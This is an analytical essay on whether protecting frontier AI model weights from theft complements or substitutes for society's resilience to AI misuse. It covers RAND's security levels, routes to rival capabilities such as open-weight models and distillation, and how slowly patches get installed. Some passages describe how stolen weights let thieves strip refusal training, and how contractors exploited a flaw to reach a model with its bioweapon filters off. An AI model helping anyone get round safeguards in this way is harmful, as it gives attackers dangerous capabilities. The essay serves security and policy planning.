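# Does securing AI model weights complement societal resilience or substitute for it?

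## What weight security and resilience each do

Weight security and resilience both limit the harm that people could do with a very capable AI model. Weight security means the measures a developer takes to prevent or delay theft of the model. Resilience is society's capacity to avoid, defend against and recover from harm at a given level of AI diffusion (the number of people who have a given capability). Companies, governments and charities have limited effort to spend on either, and how they should divide it depends partly on whether better security makes work on resilience more or less worthwhile, and vice versa.

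### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over huge quantities of data until the model does its job well. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, put the files of frontier models (the most capable of their day) in the terabytes. Developers keep them mostly in data centres, though Thiergart (2025) mentioned in a conference talk, *Security*, that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

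Model weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense is in training them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in calculations. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights and could possibly be recovered from them.

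Many of a developer's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, logs of who asks what, and the power to close accounts, operate outside the model on the developer's own servers. They don't apply to a stolen copy running on other machines. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training, but more training can undo it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite experiments suggesting that a small team with the weights can cheaply remove such safeguards. They allow for exceptions, such as methods that make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, which are harder to reverse.

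Misusing a model through its developer's systems is less serious than holding its weights, as a 2026 episode shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a developer's models. One of the models they used was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which could be reached this way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it because the weights had never left its machines. If someone had taken them, Anthropic could not have ended that person's access by cancelling a key.

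A theft is irreversible because the developer cannot reach the stolen copies, and whoever holds one can duplicate it perfectly. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise points out that a developer loses control of weights once it chooses to publish them. RAND drew the corollary that securing any particular copy of a model is worth nothing once the model is public, which matters a good deal for dividing effort between security and resilience.

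Weight security also blocks only one route to a capability. An attacker might instead learn how the developer built the model and train another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, a single digital object that a company can isolate, with know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a short conversation.

### RAND's five security levels

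For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed about 30 experts and catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | One measure the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
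| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
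| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The laptops in Thiergart's talk would have kept a company below SL2.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends more on how badly the attacker wants the model than on who the attacker is. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful at top priority, so the same country may be an SL4 attacker one year and an SL5 attacker the next. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an SL5 attack as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

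Several of the higher measures exploit the sheer size of the file. Take a weight file of one terabyte and a connection that physically cannot carry more than one megabit per second. Copying the file out takes about three months, even for an intruder who has beaten every other defence, and the developer has all that time to notice. (The figures are only for illustration, but SL4 and the draft SL5 standard both include limits of this type.)

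State-proof security is security that would probably defeat a top-priority theft attempt by a leading state, roughly SL5. The "probably" is needed because RAND defines SL5 more tentatively than the lower levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

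### Where the leading developers stand

The most recent evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of both companies. Two people familiar with the matter placed each company at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

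The report's sources are anonymous, Reuters could not verify it, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating but takes it from the same newspaper story, so it adds no independent evidence.

Anthropic's admissions are better evidence. According to Faisal, the company said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals, "at or just below" SL3 looks about right. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from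 earlier in 2026, also rated frontier companies roughly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4, including allowing only approved programs to run and capping outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforces the cap in the network, while SL4 requires it in hardware.

There are signs that even SL3 may overstate the companies' security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI's systems in September 2026. Breaking into a company's systems falls short of stealing its weights, but a criminal syndicate could presumably hire three equally skilled people. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed, from informal contact with the companies, that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. If she was right, they have gained about one level at most in a year and a half and remain roughly two levels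 short of being secure against states.

### Resilience as avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI along a chain. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, a user does something dangerous with it, and this causes an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Weight security acts on diffusion. Adaptation acts later in the chain. They define adaptation as reducing the expected damage from "a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability", and resilience as the capacity to keep adapting as new risks appear. Because this definition holds diffusion fixed, slowing a model's spread never counts as resilience. The two measures are therefore distinct, and we can ask how they affect each other.

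The framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to which link in the chain each one breaks. Its worked example is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses an AI model to write thousands of emails crafted to deceive particular people. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by keeping employees' names and contact details out of criminals' reach. Defence tries to make the attack fail, for instance by training staff to recognise such emails. Remedy limits the harm after the criminal has got in. A company might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which explains the same framework more plainly, suggests insurance or compensation for victims as a remedy when the emails are meant for fraud.

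None of these steps depends on where the criminal got the model. A theft-robust measure is a protection that still works after the weights are stolen. Examples include patched software and DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check what their customers request. A filter on the developer's server is not theft-robust, because it doesn't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere.

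Adaptation has worked before, but slowly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, when cars had already been common for decades. The number of vehicles kept growing, but seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down. Smoking is a less encouraging case because, as Bernardi and colleagues observe, measures against it came decades after people broadly understood the harm.

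### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between when a dangerous capability is foreseen or first shown and when it becomes widely available. It exists because the best models are usually available to only a few users at first. Bernardi and colleagues note that widely available systems may lag behind the frontier, and that defenders could use this lead. For example, they could use a frontier model to find and fix software flaws before widely available models can exploit them. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, to give society more time.

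Foresight lengthens the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H anticipated AI that detects software vulnerabilities and funded work on hardening infrastructure before such AI had spread. Theft can end the buffer sooner, though how much sooner depends on the thief. If the thief posts the weights online, the buffer ends with respect to everyone. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the capability stays scarce and the buffer ends only with respect to that state, though that state may be the most feared attacker.

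### Complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements when more of one raises the benefit of adding to the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers it. A smoke alarm and an escape ladder in an upstairs bedroom are complements, because people need the alarm to wake them and the ladder to get out. An umbrella and a raincoat are substitutes. Suppose the umbrella keeps off half the rain and the coat keeps off half of whatever reaches it. On a walk where 100 drops would otherwise land on someone, the coat stops 50 drops without the umbrella but only 25 with it.

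To put this generally, let $B(s, r)$ be the expected harm prevented by an amount $s$ of weight security and an amount $r$ of resilience. The marginal benefit of resilience is $\partial B/\partial r$, the extra harm prevented by a little more of it. What matters is how this changes as security rises:

$$\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial s\,\partial r} > 0 \ \text{(complements)}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial s\,\partial r} < 0 \ \text{(substitutes)}.$$

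When each measure is either present or absent, the same test is $B(\text{both}) - B(\text{first only}) - B(\text{second only}) + B(\text{neither})$. For the umbrella and the coat, this equals 75 − 50 − 50 + 0 = −25, which is negative, so they are substitutes.

The test is symmetric, so if security makes resilience more valuable, resilience makes security more valuable by the same amount. The sign of the effect depends on how much security and resilience already exist, and it can change as those amounts change. For example, the first ladder in a bedroom makes the alarm more valuable, but a fifth adds nothing to the alarm's value.

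Two measures can compete for the same money and still be complements. A household might be able to afford only the alarm or the ladder this month, even though each makes the other more valuable. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, with the rest presumably going mostly to cutting emissions. That figure doesn't show whether a sea wall is worth more or less in a world that emits less carbon. With AI, the budgets are partly separate, since developers pay for guarding their own weights while much of the work of resilience falls to governments, software maintainers, hospitals and DNA firms. The budgets do overlap in places. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, runs a programme on AI resilience, and urges people with money from the AI companies to fund security research too.

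Two intuitions about weight security and resilience are common, and Bernardi and colleagues' paper is compatible with both. One is that they are complements, because security gives society time to build resilience. If security delays a theft by a year, society has another year to patch software and set up screening, and the better it uses that year, the more the security was worth. The other is that they are substitutes, because a stolen model does less damage in a prepared society, so there is less reason to spend heavily on preventing the theft. Bernardi and colleagues similarly expect adaptation to make the open release of models safer. They call adaptation a "crucial complement" to controlling capabilities, but they use the word in its everyday sense of something that is also needed, which doesn't settle whether resilience raises or lowers the value of security.

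If both intuitions are claims about marginal benefit, the symmetry above means they cannot both be true at the same starting point. They could be true at different points, for instance one while defences are still being built and the other once they are in place. The second intuition is also nearly always true in a weaker sense. If the aim is to keep expected harm under a fixed ceiling, any useful amount of resilience reduces the security needed, whether security and resilience are complements or substitutes.

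## Estimate how much time weight security buys

Weight security delays attackers only until they can get the same capability another way. Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights perfectly secure for two years after completing it, but after six months anyone can download another model that is just as good at attacking software. Security then delays attackers' access to that capability by six months, and the remaining eighteen months add no further delay.

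Attackers who can't steal the model have several other routes to similar capabilities. They can wait for a developer to publish the weights of a comparable model (an open-weight model), or train their own model on the answers of the one they want (distillation). They can also obtain the developer's research insights, develop the capability independently, or steal a different developer's model. Not every attacker can use every route, since a criminal gang, for example, can download a frontier model if its weights are published but cannot train one.

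### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight route is the easiest to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

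Of the 93 days, 29 came after Moonshot published the weights. The gap at publication was 64 days, which is more useful here because it measures the time from when the public could first use a closed model of that quality to when anyone could have the weights of one. Raschka gives gaps of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Together with the 64 days, these average 90 days. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it, but it doesn't belong in the average because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten its score four weeks earlier.

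All of these gaps are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach today's best score. Anyone guarding Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 against Kimi's 337, needs to know the forward-looking gap, and past lags are only a rough guide to it. They probably underestimate it a little, because they come only from levels that open-weight models have already reached.

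The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on a general index has averaged four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025, and a lag of about seven months in September 2026 at working out furniture assembly from photographs.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they do in general. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry's index combines scores from a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's first such index used about fifteen, most of which test how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

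The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar answer by running the models itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests. AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

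Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, though. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so Raschka's three-month estimate may understate the lag in real-world work.

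Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making a free rival look dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who is far less worried about open-weight models than Anthropic is, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold. Five to seven months therefore looks like a reasonable planning figure for cyber. AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities, so biological weapons would need a separate estimate.

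General benchmarks can be a misleading measure of dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, which Axios took as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. That may be right, but Barry's October figure is still at the low end of Amodei's range.

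### Distillation, leaked insights and independent development

Open-weight developers keep up despite having much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines how a developer with less money might compensate.

Distillation probably helps most. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Weight security doesn't stop this, because the weights never leave the owner's machines. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens of output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

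Distillation has limits, partly because a small model cannot learn everything from a large one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use. Strong reasoning usually requires a lot of training by trial and error, which the poorer developer must still do itself.

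We don't know how much today's open-weight models depend on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security software firm, suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models, but this remains unproven. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the view that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, because Moonshot launched it after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. It's a weak counterexample, since Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or got round the defences. If distillation matters a lot, blocking it makes weight security more valuable, because attackers lose an alternative to theft.

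Rivals can also catch up by obtaining research insights, which leak more easily than weights. The experts RAND consulted thought that attackers at every skill level could plausibly get these insights from employees. Sometimes rivals need no leak, because a successful product shows them what is possible. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors released their own within months.

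But a rival who learns the method still has to train the model. Epoch uses three months as an example of how long that takes, and the rival may first need to run experiments to find out which details matter. An attacker with little computing power may gain nothing from the method alone.

Independent development is even slower for developers who lack computing power. Epoch doubts that they will overtake the leaders, and thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. But the protection that security gives to a particular capability ends once a rival matches that capability, even if the leader is still ahead overall.

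### Unreleased models

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones count from the closed model's public release, but thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight equal appears three months after the release, securing the weights could delay access to that capability by up to seven months. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

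Secrecy can lengthen the interval as well as hide part of it. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, and rivals are slower to copy an advance they haven't heard of. Limited access, such as Anthropic gave defenders to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, may have some of the same effect.

Secrecy does less to delay a rival that is working independently. Suppose a developer finishes a model in April and the rival will match it in October, whenever the developer releases it. The published lag, counted from release, will be five months if the developer releases in May and two if it releases in August. The interval that matters to a thief is six months in both cases, because the weights can be stolen from April.

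Unreleased models are also the ones most worth stealing. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a released model is worth little to a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A model that its developer uses only internally could be worth far more, particularly if it speeds up AI research. In his example, a country that is behind in the race could steal a model that makes research five times faster and use it to leap ahead. So the most determined thieves will probably target the models for which security can buy the most time.

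### Can restriction last?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, treats their paper as an unusually clear statement of a common argument. The argument is that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough people would try, society cannot reliably stop them, and one success might kill thousands or even millions. It therefore seems reckless to rely on defences that might fail, and safer to deny such people the models altogether.

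Toner agrees about the danger but rejects the remedy. Training the best model of the day costs more each year, but once a model has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She therefore distinguishes frontier targets, which are policies aimed at the best systems of the time, from fixed-capability targets, which are aimed at one level of ability. Helping a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed capability, and it stays just as dangerous as the cost of obtaining it falls.

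Part of this fall comes from better algorithms, which RAND says halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run costing $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, would cost about $10 million two years later and $1.2 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. Running the model gets easier too. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the interval at a year or less.

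A government would have to watch more people and smaller machines every year to hold back a fixed level of AI capability, and its restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough to make one and the authorities had to monitor anyone who had such a plot.

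The idea predates this dispute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how using computing power more efficiently lets more people afford a given capability and lets those with the most computing power reach new ones. This second group therefore tends to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some time to prepare before others catch up. Toner's adaptation buffer is the same interval, considered from a policy perspective.

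A supporter of nonproliferation could reply that holding on to the lead is enough, because defenders will always have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of adaptation. The lead doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since hospitals and power companies would still have to put the better models to use before the attackers arrived.

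Toner argues convincingly against indefinite restriction, but she doesn't show that adaptation will succeed. She concedes that AI may advance too fast for society to adapt, or that the necessary defences may be too hard to build. If nobody could prepare in time for a certain kind of engineered pandemic, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would be right that resilience is inadequate, and Toner would still be right that restriction cannot last. They disagree mostly about how well society can prepare, because the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls whichever side is right about that.

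Toner makes an exception for frontier targets. Export controls won't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many countries or companies can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. She also doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because she is much less confident that society could adapt to them. The frontier exception matters for weight security because stolen weights go out of date. A state that wants to stay level with the leading developer has to keep stealing, so each new model is worth securing even as older capabilities spread.

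She also supports keeping frontier models private for the months or years before open equivalents appear, because this delay lengthens the adaptation buffer. She recommends better forecasting for the same reason. She says her views are not so different from the real views of some nonproliferation advocates, whose aims include preventing China from stealing American models. Her case against nonproliferation is therefore compatible with weight security, but it does mean that a developer should count the benefit in months, or at most a few years, for any one capability.

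### Theft from the least protected developer

Perfectly securing one model gains little time if a rival leaves an equally good one exposed. If ten companies have similar models, a state can steal from whichever one protects its model least. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He isn't a neutral party on what one company should spend, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

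If each company independently has a 10% chance per year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is one minus the product of each company's chance of avoiding theft.

| Situation | Chance that all ten escape | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Every company has a 10% risk | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% | 65% |
| One becomes perfectly secure, nine stay at 10% | 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% | 61% |
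| All ten halve their risk to 5% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% | 40% |

Perfect security at one company lowers the total risk by about four percentage points, while halving the risk at all ten companies lowers it by 25. Securing only one company may help even less, because a state that finds it too hard to hack can target the other nine.

Assuming that thefts are independent may overstate the chance that at least one happens. Companies use many of the same suppliers and software, so one flaw could expose all of them. In the extreme case, where either all ten companies lose their weights together or none does, the yearly risk of theft is 10%. Improving everyone's security still reduces the risk more than perfecting one company's, because halving the chance of the shared failure lowers the risk to 5%, while perfecting one company's security leaves it at 10%.

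The argument depends much more on whether the companies are similar. With only two companies, the chance of at least one theft is 19%, and perfect security at one cuts it to 10%. If one company has an unreleased model well ahead of the rest, a thief can't get that capability by stealing from the others, so the risk of theft depends almost entirely on the leader's own security. A company with a long lead therefore has a good reason to secure itself first, while one with close competitors has a good reason to press for common standards.

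### How to estimate λ and μ

Two monthly rates summarise all this. The theft rate, λ, is the chance per month that an attacker steals the weights. The other-route rate, μ, is the chance per month that attackers get the same capability without that theft. A rough estimate takes five steps.

1. **Fix the model, the capability and the attacker.** Criminals mostly have to wait for published weights, while a state may develop a model itself or rob another company. A state's theft need not help criminals much, because, as Banerjee argues, publishing stolen weights would be diplomatically costly.

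2. **Estimate λ from the developer's security and the attacker's effort.** Starting from a yearly chance of theft $p$, the monthly rate is $\lambda = 1-(1-p)^{1/12}$, so 10% a year becomes about 0.9% a month. The record offers a weak check. If five developers had each guarded frontier weights for three years without a known theft, that would be 180 developer-months, and a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would put λ below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. But this covers only thefts that somebody noticed, and future models may attract much more effort.

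3. **Turn the open-weight lag into a rate.** Use the lag at publication for the relevant capability, and add the time the model spends unreleased. With six months of lag and two of secrecy, the wait averages eight months, so μ is about 1/8, or 12.5% a month.

4. **Add only the routes that the lag leaves out.** Open-weight developers already use distillation and other people's insights, so counting these again would make μ too high. Theft from other companies is a separate route. Nine similar companies with a yearly risk of 10% each add about 7.6% a month for a state, which brings its μ to about 19%.

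5. **Repeat the estimate with other plausible numbers.** A total wait of three months gives a μ of 33%, and one of ten months gives 10%. If a decision changes within that range, the lag deserves more research before anyone commits much money.

With constant rates, the average wait before the attacker gets the capability is roughly 1/(λ + μ) months. If μ is 12.5% and λ is 0.9%, the wait is about seven and a half months, and perfect security would add only half a month. If a state tried hard enough to raise λ to 12.5% as well, the wait would be four months, and perfect security would double it. Constant rates are a simplification, because none of the four open-weight models in the average above arrived within two months of the closed model it matched, so the true μ starts close to zero and rises later.

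These estimates go out of date quickly. The clearest sign is a new open-weight model that matches the secured one on tests of the relevant capability, because anyone who can run the new model no longer has to wait for that capability.

After a leap at the frontier, by contrast, the average of past lags may underestimate the next one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber, and AISI cautioned that its lag estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a jump.

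The gap can also close without a new model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how more computing power at the time of use, or better tools around a model, can improve an existing one. In one example, a technique for combining many attempts let a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If testers measured the lag with ordinary settings, their estimate may be too long once such a technique spreads.

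Changes in who publishes weights also matter. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have both wavered over whether to release theirs. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, criminals would wait longer, but the Chinese state might not. Cheaper access to chips would shorten the wait for both, whereas AI that speeds up research mainly at the richest companies would lengthen it. A newly disclosed break-in, an independent security review, or any sign that a state has made a developer's weights a top target should prompt a new estimate of λ.

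## Estimate how long protective measures take to build

Securing model weights delays attackers, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders can finish during it. The build time, τ, is the number of months until theft-robust measures are in place. If attackers must wait eight months for a capability, defenders can finish a six-month defence in time but not a two-year one.

### The slowest stage

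Somebody has to notice a danger, pay for a response, develop it, distribute it and persuade people to adopt it. If these stages follow one another, τ is their sum:

$$\tau = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{fund}} + t_{\text{develop}} + t_{\text{distribute}} + t_{\text{adopt}}$$

The completion date therefore depends most on the longest stage. If the first four stages take a month each and adoption takes twelve, the total is 16 months. An AI system that cut development to a day would reduce the total to about 15 months, while halving the adoption time would reduce it to 10. Defenders can run some stages at the same time, but the total can't be shorter than the longest stage.

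Moderna settled on a design for its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer got an injection on 16 March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. A perfect AI designer would have saved two of those days. Adoption then took longer than development and authorisation combined. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

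Software is moving the same way, because AI speeds up writing code much more than installing it. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how engineers using Anthropic's Fable model took less than two weeks to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a language that prevents many common flaws. Rescorla doubts that such rewrites are always safer, since nobody can carefully review so much new code so quickly. But if development shrinks to weeks, adoption will account for most of τ.

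### How long software fixes take to install

The best evidence on adoption comes from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which catalogues flaws that attackers are already exploiting. CISA lists a flaw only if a remedy exists, so delays in fixing these flaws mostly reflect slow installation of the remedy.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 43 days for an organisation to fix one of these flaws completely, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. Verizon drew on more than 13,000 organisations and measured from when a scanner detected the flaw. The whole interval from a fix's release to its installation is probably longer than 43 days, because the fix had often been out for a while before the scan and the median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished fixing.

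Other measurements are longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports a median of 174 days for flaws in the catalogue and 621 days for others. Edwards's employer, Bitsight, collected the data in 2023 by scanning more than a million organisations from outside. Verizon's figures come from organisations that already run scanning software, which are probably more careful than average. The gap between 43 and 174 days may therefore reflect differences between the samples as much as any real change since 2023.

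Fixing most copies of a flaw is much quicker than fixing all of them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that the median time to fix a single copy has held steady at nine days. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerable computers, and its staff have an even chance of fixing each one in any nine-day period. They will fix about half in the first nine days, but it will take an average of 67 days from the start to fix them all.

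The last flaws take longer to fix than the early pace suggests. In Verizon's data for 2025, which cover 527 million instances of flaws, 35% were still open after 28 days. At that pace only 1% would have been open after four months, but the share leveled off at 9%, or about 47 million instances that seem unlikely to be fixed soon. A criminal gang that will extort anybody can find plenty of victims among those. For preventing mass harm, it matters more whether power stations, hospitals and waterworks have flaws among them.

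Technology companies are among the quickest to patch. They took 93 days to fix critical flaws in the catalogue, according to *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*, Help Net Security's article on the Bitsight study. Edwards also found that organisations with more employees fixed flaws sooner. But large companies can still leave critical flaws unpatched. Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, reports research by the security firm Chainguard in which billion-dollar companies blamed business priorities and the disruption patching causes.

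Healthcare was average in the Bitsight study, but Bitsight sees only machines that face the internet, and hospitals have the most trouble with their internal devices. The research agency ARPA-H estimates that healthcare technology can take over a year to patch at scale, whereas proactive makers of consumer products patch theirs in days or weeks. Hospitals have a huge number of connected devices and few IT staff, and they can't easily take equipment out of use to test a fix. In a 2026 survey that the trade magazine 24x7 describes, 44% of healthcare organisations said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws, and 28% ran equipment that its makers no longer support. Some of that equipment will never get a fix, so τ is the time the hospital takes to afford a replacement.

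Healthcare organisations are slow to fix security weaknesses even when they know about them. Sutherland (2025), in *Healthcare Resolves Less Than Two-Thirds of "Serious" Security Findings*, reports that those that hired testers to break into their systems resolved 57% of the serious weaknesses found. These fixes took a median of 58 days, compared with 20 days in hospitality. The half-life, which also accounts for weaknesses still open, was 244 days.

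Water utilities are hard to reach because there are so many. Microsoft counts 156,000 public water systems in the United States, more than 97% of which serve fewer than 10,000 customers. Many of these presumably have no security staff. Tenable, a security company, found that energy companies and utilities were among the slowest to fix one flaw that spies had exploited in Cisco equipment. Government bodies were among the fastest, and they took 116 days on average.

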